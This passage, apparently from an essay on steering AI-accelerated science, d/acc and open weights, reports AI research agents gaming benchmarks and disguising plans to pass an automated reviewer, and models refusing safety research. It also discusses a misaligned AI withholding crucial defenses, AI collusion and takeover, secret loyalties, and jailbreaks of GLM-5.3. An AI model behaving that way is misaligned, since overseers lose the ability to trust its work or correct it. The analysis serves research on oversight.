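Studies in other fields have found similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models proposed the tasks and general methods that people went on to use, but rarely the concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones were less likely to succeed. They rated proposals with no human counterpart lowest, which suggests these were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

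Models can also judge proposals too leniently. In tests for *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones.

Training may help models judge which research is worth pursuing. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at rating research pitches in management. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better, and also outperformed human experts. A holder could train models on its own records of successful projects. But a model trained on publication decisions learns what journals publish, which may not be what protects people. To learn that, it would need a record of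 which past research turned out to be protective, and such a record would be short and hard to agree on.

Scientists already let AI influence their research choices. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but when working on a specific question they usually brought their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. A developer whose models are biased toward certain topics could therefore unintentionally steer some research, including research by people who chose their own field.

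### More ideas than laboratories can test

Poor judgment does more harm when testing is slow. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues reported on a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

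Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the output. For someone saving seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

The scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not examine how good the untested hypotheses were, though he suspects many are worth considering.

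The quality of the backlog matters. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a year and one in ten is good. If it picks at random, it finds about one good idea a year, whether AI gives it 20 candidates or 2,000. Better selection or more laboratory capacity would help. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but the tests of research judgment suggest it is not yet reliable at this.

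About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged more predictable projects in their own work. Someone looking for an unusual defense against a new kind of pathogen might need to resist that tendency.

Having many automated researchers gives a holder much less control over the development of vaccines than of software. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says automated laboratories can mostly handle only some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. A holder trying to develop vaccines before pathogens would need laboratories, animals and clinical trials as well as chips.

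### Whether automated researchers do honest work

A holder could choose the right project and still get bad research if its agents cheat. In the alignment experiment, Chen and colleagues scanned all 1,601 of the agents' attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by luck. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it. Some attempts involved more than one of these methods. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

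Those results are reassuring only for agents that are not trying hard to hide. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not, and warn that a more determined system might tamper with the scoring itself. The evaluation also relied on fixed tests, which make many tricks visible.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how work that is harder to check could go wrong without any dishonesty. Automated researchers could produce a convincing body of work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and the developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This differs from failing to find a solution, because a developer that knows it has failed can stop.

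Souly, Kirk and colleagues also tested directly for deliberate sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they checked whether four frontier models would undermine safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research. Refusals are at least visible, but a project that depends on those models still loses the work. All four models are about a year old, and newer ones are better able to hide what they do.

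Limiting automated researchers to a few holders does not by itself make them safe, since laboratories' own agents caused security incidents in 2026, including the "Hugging Face incident" mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Would staff notice a missing defense?

An AI system might sabotage steering by doing good research on everything except the defenses that could stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson debated this in July 2025, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo 2025). Kokotajlo was the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, comes to trust AI systems that secretly work against humanity. Vitalik Buterin had replied that better defenses could make an AI takeover much harder. Kokotajlo worried that in this scenario the AI systems would build those defenses.

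He thought a misaligned system could easily run plenty of impressive defensive projects while leaving out the important ones, the few that would work against it. He compared this to OpenAI's governance. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, he argued, they would invest in better corporate governance and lobby to make it mandatory. Outsiders don't treat the absence of such work as proof of bad intentions, because they don't agree on what the company should be doing.

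Davidson replied that a system holding back research would risk getting caught. Staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea the system had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the system not to hold back. He conceded that a real company would probably not make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the effort would help.

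Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, tried to settle which comparison fits. A few nonprofits would hardly change what OpenAI does, but the US government and most of civil society together probably would. He thought a company whose entire staff wanted defensive technology would be more like the second group. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the system, with only a few suspicious junior employees. So they disagreed more about whether anyone in charge would want to use the method than about the method itself.

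The method has a weakness that the debate did not cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts list 50 good ideas and an honest system has a 30% chance of missing each one. It would miss 15 on average, and usually between 9 and 21. A dishonest system with the same miss rate that also deliberately omits the one idea that could stop it would miss 15.7 on average, so counting the missed ideas would not distinguish the two. The method will generally catch a system that withholds many ideas much more easily than one that withholds a single crucial one.

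Davidson's test therefore works best early on, while experts still know about as much as the system, and for defenses that people can name in advance, such as filtering indoor air. In those cases, staff don't have to debate why the system left something out. They can order it to do the work and check whether the result performs as well as experts expect.

Kokotajlo's worry is stronger once the system knows much more than its overseers, because no expert may think of the missing defense. Lists written by people may soon become a weak check, since the agents in the alignment experiment beat the best human ideas within hours. If the disagreements in the safety benchmark are typical, experts would also struggle to agree on which missing ideas were great. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that AI systems could produce poor versions of the crucial defenses. Staff would catch that only if they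 could test those defenses against a realistic attack.

If several companies have comparable systems, staff could compare one company's AI with another's instead of with human experts. A single project could not do this unless it kept separately trained systems to compare. The comparison would fail if all the systems shared the same fault. Demski thought this likely because companies train their models with similar methods and data. Finnveden suspected that misaligned systems would cooperate with one another.

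Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned system. He doubted that any company that close would have one, because he expected making AI safe to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought even a six-month delay could be acceptable, because building the physical infrastructure for defense or a takeover would take years. He saw this as a reason to oppose a single project. If construction does take that long, a second-best but honest system would still have time to expose what the leading one had left out.

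### What the Genesis Mission chose to speed up

A laboratory has commercial reasons to neglect protective work, and in one sample week Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its computing power for AI research. A government doesn't need to earn revenue from its research, so it might steer better. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, shows what one government chose. The order required the Department of Energy to identify at least 20 national challenges for AI to help solve, and the department published 26.

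The Genesis Mission steers research through targets, data and computing. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets goals such as building nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. It offers researchers data that nobody else has, including more than 30 years of records from nuclear cleanup. A common platform is supposed to connect these data with the department's supercomputers, AI models and experimental facilities. The department aims to shorten the time to a solution from years to months.

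| Area | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, security and research | 8 | Producing weapons materials, detecting nuclear threats |
| Energy and resources | 6 | Reactors, fusion, the power grid, critical minerals |
| Basic science and research tools | 6 | Quantum computing, automated laboratories |
| Industry and infrastructure | 5 | Microelectronics, biotechnology, data centers |
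| Nuclear cleanup | 1 | Treating radioactive tank waste |

Only four of the 26 challenges are mainly about reducing a hazard: nuclear cleanup, nuclear threat response, safeguards against proliferation and tracing the source of nuclear material. None of the 26 is devoted to vaccines, software repair or AI safety. The biotechnology challenge is mostly about fuels, chemicals and other products, and mentions biosecurity only among the expected benefits.

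Some of the Department of Energy's choices may work against the order that supporters of differential technological development want. Two of its challenges aim to speed up quantum algorithms and quantum hardware, including the error correction that a code-breaking quantum computer would need. The department has good scientific reasons to want quantum computers, but operators have not finished switching to post-quantum encryption, and no challenge on its list aims to speed up that switch. The program's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, and speeding up everything equally would leave the order unchanged.

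Most of the challenges on the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission list grew out of projects already under way at its 17 national laboratories, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress. The institute advises the department to choose fewer goals and notes that the Manhattan Project had one. Narrowing the list would be politically difficult, because some laboratories would lose out and members of Congress might oppose a program that did not benefit their state. A government can therefore fail to steer for reasons unrelated to AI or profit.

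Limited funding also reduces the mission's influence. When IFP assessed the mission in mid-2026, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform. It had closed applications for another $294 million for work on the challenges, but had not announced the recipients. The two sums together are about 0.6% of the more than $100 billion that IFP says industry has invested in new data centers. Trump's budget requested $1.2 billion for a new office to support the mission, but the House had signaled that it would not provide the money.

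The department tries to make up the difference through partnerships. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with it. Members of its consortium are expected to contribute computing power, AI use or expertise in return for access to the department's data and facilities. If that exchange works, the government could steer some private research capacity without owning it.

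By mid-2026 the mission had delivered a list of goals, the platform awards and these partnerships, but no finished results from the challenges. Even teams funded soon afterwards would have had only a few months to work by December. That is too little time to judge a ten-year program, but in the timing model, offense arrived in less than five months when research ran at ten times the original speed, and the mission took longer than that just to choose its goals and first teams.

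## Spreading the capacity and strengthening defenses

The Genesis Mission does not give protective research a large share of its capacity, and as far as the figures show, neither do the leading laboratories. Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc) does not depend on them changing their priorities. He wants many independent people to build protections using AI nearly as good as the leaders', with laws and funding that make this work profitable. If this succeeds, protections can come first without anyone setting the order of technologies.

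### Why d/acc has three parts

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that the name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The approach covers physical security, biology, computer security and information. Buterin defends combining its principles by asking what happens to people who give up one of them.

Some people want decentralized acceleration whether or not it favors defense. They may escape a dictatorship by the group they fear, but if attacking stays easier than defending, they will constantly risk catastrophe or the rise of a "protector" who never gives up power.

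Others want to decentralize defense and slow technology down. Buterin thinks delay is very harmful and lets whoever cheats most cleverly get ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far.

Centralizers want to accelerate defense without decentralizing it. Buterin objects that the center is often itself the source of risk, and his main example is Covid. Research that several major governments funded may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive rules provoked a political backlash. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so the other two examples are better evidence. They show that a central body's mistake affects everyone who relies on it.

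Buterin applies the same objection to AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), arguing that a world that builds one dominant AI and hopes it is aligned has no countermeasures if that AI is misaligned. He expects political pressure to tie such a system closely to the military, which would make alignment harder. A misaligned AI could also take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack. He would rather strengthen everyone's defenses ("armor the sheep") than try to eliminate every threat ("hunt down all the wolves").

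Kokotajlo agrees that building a single dominant AI is dangerous, but he thinks this preference for defense cannot always hold. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would decide case by case whether to rely on defense.

Buterin also argues that defense is hopeless mainly if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody roughly keeps up. Opponents of open weights often think defense is hopeless and conclude that a careful group must reach superintelligence first. If Buterin is right, the large lead that centralizers want as a safety margin would create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

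### Cutting transmission eighteenfold

In one ending of AI 2027, the leading AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and kills nearly everyone. Buterin thinks protections already under development could make such an attack fail. They would lower a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people who catch it from each infected person. An outbreak dies out if that number stays below 1.

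He guesses that cleaner air, from ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps, would cut transmission by a factor of 4; tests that tell people immediately to quarantine, by a factor of 3; and a simple boost to the immune defenses of the airways, by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives 18, which he rounds to "perhaps 10-20x".

He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Each measles case is usually estimated to cause 12 to 18 new infections. The full 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, which is only just enough. A 10-fold reduction, the bottom of his range, would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread among people without immunity. Even a 10-fold reduction would lower the figure for the original Covid strain from roughly 3 to 0.3.

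Multiplying the three numbers assumes that each layer removes the same fraction of whatever the others leave, but in practice the layers overlap. Someone who tests positive and stays home no longer infects colleagues, but the office may already have had filters and the home may have none. Cleaner air also does little against a disease that spreads by touch.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has all three layers. If a layer that cuts transmission *f* times reaches only a share *c* of it, the part that remains is 1 − *c* + *c*/*f*. The total reduction then falls quickly:

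| Share of transmission each layer reaches | Total reduction if the gaps are unrelated | Total reduction if the same places lack all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 18 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 6.7 times |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, since a town that can't afford air filters probably can't afford constant testing either. But even at 80% coverage with the gaps in the same places, the layers would stop the original Covid strain.

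A reproduction number below 1 does not protect the people an attacker infects directly. Each of them leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, counting their own, which is about three if *R* is 0.67. An attacker who released a pathogen in a hundred airports could still do terrible harm. Buterin concedes that an AI waging biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He hopes only that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a strong position. His argument leaves out mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize) and swarms of tiny killer drones.

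The defenses also require that local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, that the AI cannot hack all of their systems at once, and that it does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin admits that many of these measures look unrealistic on a short schedule. He argues, however, that AI 2027 assumes an AI that can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, and that the second-best AI could then install filters and sensors in buildings. This is a good reply to that scenario, but it helps less if AI can design pathogens years before robots can fit out buildings. Human builders and electricians would then have to do most of the work in advance.

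### Finding bugs before the attackers do

Buterin is most optimistic about software. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, it will find plenty of flaws, but if everyone has one, developers can run it as part of the automatic checks that code must pass before release, leaving attackers little to find. He expects the remaining bugs to come from misunderstanding what people want a program to do, or to be in unimportant components, where companies would rather have more features than fewer flaws. He thinks neither kind should give an attacker control of life-critical systems.

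Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the developer uses a tool to find and fix 80 before release. An attacker with the same tool may find nothing new, because it flags the same 80. An attacker with a better tool that finds those 80 and 15 more can exploit the 15. Equal access therefore helps defenders more than it does in the earlier model with independent searches, and a lead is correspondingly dangerous when attackers hold it.

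Buterin's evidence is partly the falling bug rates in an AI-generated survey of the best-secured code, and he says he is more optimistic than most people in cybersecurity. Ellis (2026) is more pessimistic in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*. He argues that an attacker's AI can test attacks on tens of thousands of targets without asking permission, while defenders wait for budgets and change approvals. Better checks before release also don't fix programs that people installed twenty years ago. Ellis describes a Windows XP machine still running at an airport because it depends on software that nobody has updated.

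Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to Ellis's view. Microsoft's November security update dealt with 1,252 vulnerabilities, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026), and security teams had to weigh the danger of each one against the risk that the fix would break something else. At 15 minutes per vulnerability, this would take one person nearly eight weeks. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, describes a run of outages at airlines, banks and government agencies, and blames rushed fixes and long-neglected systems as well as AI attackers. Even if defenders win in the end, as Buterin expects, they may have several very bad years first.

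### Steering without an owner

After Buterin's first essay on d/acc, Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) observed that markets often undersupply safety and security because people can benefit from them without paying. Buterin had not explained which market changes would correct this, but his 2025 essays suggest several.

The first is legal liability. Buterin would put much of it on users, since they decide what an AI does. Being liable would lead them to prefer AI that follows their instructions closely over AI that acts on its own. Many users could not pay for a disaster, so he would also hold deployers (companies that offer an AI as a service) liable. He is open to including developers, on the principle that those who keep control over a system should use part of that control for the public's benefit.

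His most unusual proposal is to make owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose a company faces a 1% yearly chance that attackers will use its servers to do $100 million of damage to other people. Better security would cost $400,000 a year and halve that chance, preventing an expected $500,000 of damage a year. Preventing that damage saves the company money only if it is liable, in which case it buys the security.

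If the company has only $10 million to lose, the expected saving falls to $50,000, so the company does nothing. Liability therefore works best on large companies, or where the law requires insurance. Buterin acknowledges that it cannot reach militaries. It also fails if a catastrophe leaves no courts to enforce it.

Liability would steer automated researchers indirectly. If thousands of companies have to pay for break-ins, they will buy security tools, and defensive work will be profitable for whoever has research capacity. Nobody has to draw up a list of good technologies, which a government could get wrong or interest groups could capture. Buterin thinks fixed rules also go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

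Public AI would provide models and computing power as a public service. Buterin supports it in *My response to AI 2027* because it would let people who run essential infrastructure act on new capabilities quickly. Public AI would also fix a weakness of open weights, which are of little use for research without chips.

Finally, someone has to pay for defenses that have no business model, such as an open-source vaccine. Buterin has long promoted quadratic funding, in which a common pool tops up private donations according to how many people give. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so it gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each but only $100 if one person gives $100. Critics call the method a popularity contest, and Buterin agrees that it neglects obscure components that everyone else's software depends on.

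His newer idea, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models extrapolate from the jurors' answers to thousands of other comparisons, and the mechanism gives most weight to the models that agree best with the jury. Models were close to chance at comparing pairs of safety proposals, so they may do poorly here too. But comparing existing projects by how much others use them should be easier than predicting which ideas will work.

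### Whether a hardware switch brings central control back

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90-99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a security chip that lets it run only with a weekly signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so the bodies could not exempt a friendly government. Consumer computers would not need the chip.

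This gives the three bodies central control over whether large-scale AI runs, but not over what it researches. They could not require vaccines to be developed before viruses, or keep the best models for themselves, so they would be much less powerful than a national project. But any one of them could stop large-scale AI altogether by refusing to sign. If each independently had a 2% chance a year of wrongly refusing, because of blackmail or a political dispute, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 6% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce it to about 0.1%, but then two of the bodies would have to agree before a necessary pause could begin.

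Cheating is the larger problem. Suppose the switch stops 95% of the world's computing power, but one military secretly keeps its 3% running. Its share of working computing power would rise from 3% to 60%, and a pause designed to treat everyone equally would have created a dominant actor. Buterin calls for random inspections and insists that militaries must not be exempt, but he expects them to push hard for an exemption. The scheme would also have to deal with chips made before it began.

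A pause also slows defensive research, so it matters when it begins. In the earlier timing model with ten times the original research capacity, a steerer with a fifth of that capacity gets defense into use five and a half months after offense arrives. If the pause starts on the first day, it slows both sides equally, and defense is still five and a half months behind once the pause ends.

If the pause starts when the defense is ready but not yet deployed, the offense is two weeks from completion. A 90% cut stretches those two weeks to five months, one month short of what deployment needs. A 99% cut delays the offense until after a year-long pause ends. The switch would therefore be most useful for covering a deployment lag, and someone would have to recognize the right moment to use it.

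Buterin prefers this to a plan in which the United States races ahead and then forces limits on China, because this approach limits everyone equally. He calls both liability and the switch stopgaps. What needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop within about five years, so the time these measures gain is useful only if people use it to build defenses.

### What critics of d/acc expect to go wrong

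The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that people could build all of these defenses given half a century, but that if AI matches people in three years and far exceeds them three years later, accelerating good technologies is too slow and someone has to slow the bad ones. Buterin largely accepts this, and proposed the hardware switch in reply. He also says his arguments grow stronger the longer AI takes, which means the d/acc program is weakest if AI arrives quickly, the case that worries its critics most.

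Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, doubts that people would build the defenses even if they had time. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in prevention. Buterin's instruments are meant to address this failure by making defense profitable, but few of them exist yet. His 2025 essay cites existing work on open-source vaccines and indoor air, but that work is far from the coverage his disease example requires.

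Even rivals only months behind might lose. Kokotajlo thinks that a misaligned superintelligence with a six-month lead could find a strategy the defenders had not considered, or sabotage their countermeasures. Davidson replies that physical construction takes years. That reply is stronger for air filters than for software, where a six-month lead could expose every unpatched system at once. Demski objects more generally that listing the ways an AI might attack and blocking each one misses whatever better method the AI thinks of. Filters and secure software would still have some value, because they reduce any attacker's options.

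Having several powerful AI systems would help less if all of them were misaligned and cooperated with each other, as Finnveden suspects misaligned systems would. The commenter GideonF thought one of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it, and Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much. For d/acc to work against AI takeover, then, at least one system near the frontier has to be trustworthy.

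Buterin faces the opposite criticism from people who don't want anyone to steer. In a16z's podcast *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, who runs the chip startup Extropic, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Verdon helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement whose name d/acc adapts. Supporters of e/acc think technological growth results from competition among countless people and is too complex for anyone to direct. In their view, a company or country that holds back loses ground to others. They also think nobody should try to direct growth, because whoever gains the power to direct research will use it against competitors.

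The claim that nobody can steer technology is too strong. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals as technologies that people restricted even though large industries profited from them. The worry about who would hold the power to steer it is harder to dismiss. Buterin shares that worry, so he relies on liability and funding, which leave the choice of projects to others. He disagrees with e/acc about what happens if technology makes attack easier than defense, because growth alone would then give people no protection.

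### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over open weights

Open weights are the hardest case for d/acc because they spread power and may also help attackers. Buterin thinks treating open weights as bad in principle is becoming more dangerous, but he does not think accelerating frontier AI is good just because someone does it openly.

The dispute became concrete in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It judged the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use the model. It then released the weights for anyone to use and modify. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned about open models with such skills, according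 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic had announced a comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the new model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release gave malicious actors significantly more ability, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

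Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be luck. On a harder test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model had both scored zero.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits commercially if open ones are seen as dangerous. But other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked it first among open-weight models at hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks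 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It failed the other ten, so it was far from a reliable attacker.

What attackers did with it is a harder question. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) had argued a few weeks earlier that little had visibly changed in the month after the weights came out. Lambert thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because attacks would have increased but not changed in kind. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Someone exploiting a browser bug, for example, still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

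A rush of critical flaws then came to light in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting tool GitLab, in what people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software.

The October surge in announced flaws does not settle the dispute. A company knows about any flaw it announces, so the surge may partly reflect defenders using AI well. But attackers can learn from the announcements which flaws to exploit until everyone has installed the repairs. The announcements also don't show whether attackers used open models, closed ones or neither. There is little evidence that would resolve the dispute, such as investigations that trace break-ins to particular models.

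Supporters of open weights can point to cases where closed models failed defenders. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff used an open model to analyze the attack because their questions triggered the closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the leader of a software team describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's own security requests. The newsletter *when guardrails go wrong* concludes that openness makes technology safer and accuses closed developers of lobbying to hold back competitors.

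These cases support giving defenders reliable access, which vetted programs could also provide. With open weights, defenders don't have to apply first and no company can shut them out during an emergency, but the same is true for attackers. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that got xAI's Grok 4.5 to comply with harmful requests in general.

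Restricting one company's release may no longer do much to limit AI-assisted hacking. Uren (2026) reported in June that the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were telling organizations to prepare for faster attacks. He took this to mean that they no longer believed anyone could limit AI's hacking ability to well-meaning users. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For software, the realistic choice is mainly how defenders use those months.

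### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer could publish a model's weights while trying to withhold one dangerous skill. According to *Media Monitor*, one approach researchers are pursuing is to train models without harmful data. This may reduce hacking ability only slightly, because much of that ability comes from being good at programming, which developers have good reason to keep improving. As a hypothetical example, if the previous model scored 30% on a hacking test and a new open model would score 90%, or 80% with cyberattack material left out of its training, the omission would cancel only a sixth of the gain.

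Even a small reduction in a model's test score could matter for long attacks. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the score is the chance of completing each one. A model at 90% would finish the whole attack 35% of the time, and a model at 80% only 11% of the time. But if the attacker gets two tries at every step, those figures rise to 90% and 66%, and most of the protection is gone. Attackers who are patient or run many copies of the model will usually get more than two tries.

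They could also retrain the model on the missing material. *Media Monitor* cites researchers who found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests. It also cites a recent preprint that found no current technique withstands every kind of tampering. Still, teaching a model something new should take more effort than removing its refusals. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

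Leaving dangerous material out of training data probably protects better against pathogens than against hacking. Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is narrower than programming skill, so a developer might remove more of it with less harm to the model's other abilities. Defenders would also lose less, because people can install air filters without knowing how to enhance a virus, while someone repairing software has to find the same flaws as the attacker.

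By the d/acc standard of favoring defense, this is a reason to publish capable models for software work while withholding the details of pathogen design. Others will still want open models to prevent a mass concentration of power, which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls the clearest argument for them.

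## Guarding against domination by whoever holds the capacity

Preventing a mass concentration of power is a different aim from building defenses, although d/acc includes both. If a single project steered the order of technologies perfectly, most of the defensive argument for wide access would disappear, but people who want power distributed would still object that everyone outside the project depended on its goodwill.

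### What is wrong with a steerer who chooses well

The philosopher Philip Pettit treats freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live much as he likes, but the master can change his mind at any time. A scientist who can get automated researchers only from the steerer is in a much milder version of that position. Even if the steerer approved every request for ten years, the scientist would still have good reason not to propose a study of the steerer's conduct.

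A project that steers technology also makes mistakes, and wide access lets other people find them. If the project wrongly gave up on a kind of air filter, a university with its own automated researchers could still test it. If the project held all the capacity, only the people who made the mistake could redo the work.

People also disagree about what counts as protection. A system that tracks infections can stop an epidemic, but a government can also use it to track its opponents, so some countries would want it early and others not at all. With many holders, each country can decide for itself and compare results with the others, whereas a single steerer has to choose for everyone.

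A project that sets the order of technologies for the world also raises a question of legitimacy, because it has something closer to a government's power than a company's, and most of the people it affects never agreed to that. A company that sells a good product gains influence too, but its customers choose to buy the product and can stop. An international project would have a better claim to legitimacy, but if the important decisions all came within a few months, voters would hardly have time to consider them.

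*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds practical dangers of putting one organization in charge. The organization might fix its own values permanently, the prospect of ultimate power would draw ruthless people into competing to lead it, and rival states might strike pre-emptively. The essay also lists dangers of having many holders, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons and repeated attempts at takeover. It gives no probabilities for any of these dangers and argues only that people have neglected the case for many holders.

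These reasons don't determine how much extra danger from pathogens or hacking to accept in return for wider access. That depends partly on how easily whoever steers the order of technologies could turn research capacity into power over everything else.

### How a hold on research becomes wider power

Seizing a country has required many helpers, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do these helpers' jobs, removing the protection that the need for them provides. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and a small group having exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

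A laboratory with automated researchers could reach a dominant position gradually, beginning by needing fewer people. Today dozens or hundreds of employees can see some part of a major model release, and any of them might object to building a secret loyalty into it. If each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, 100 people would stop it about 87% of the time, and 5 people about 10%. A large staff is therefore a safeguard, by the same formula under which the risk of an attack rises with the number of potential attackers.

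Employees are not fully independent of one another, however, and they may side with the person at the top. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff used their power against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

The laboratory would also keep its best systems to itself. Its leaders could use them to plan, persuade and hack, while everyone else had only weaker models to defend themselves with. If automated researchers trained the next generation of models, they could pass on a secret loyalty without any person writing it into the data. Governments and companies that bought the resulting products would then rely on systems that served someone else.

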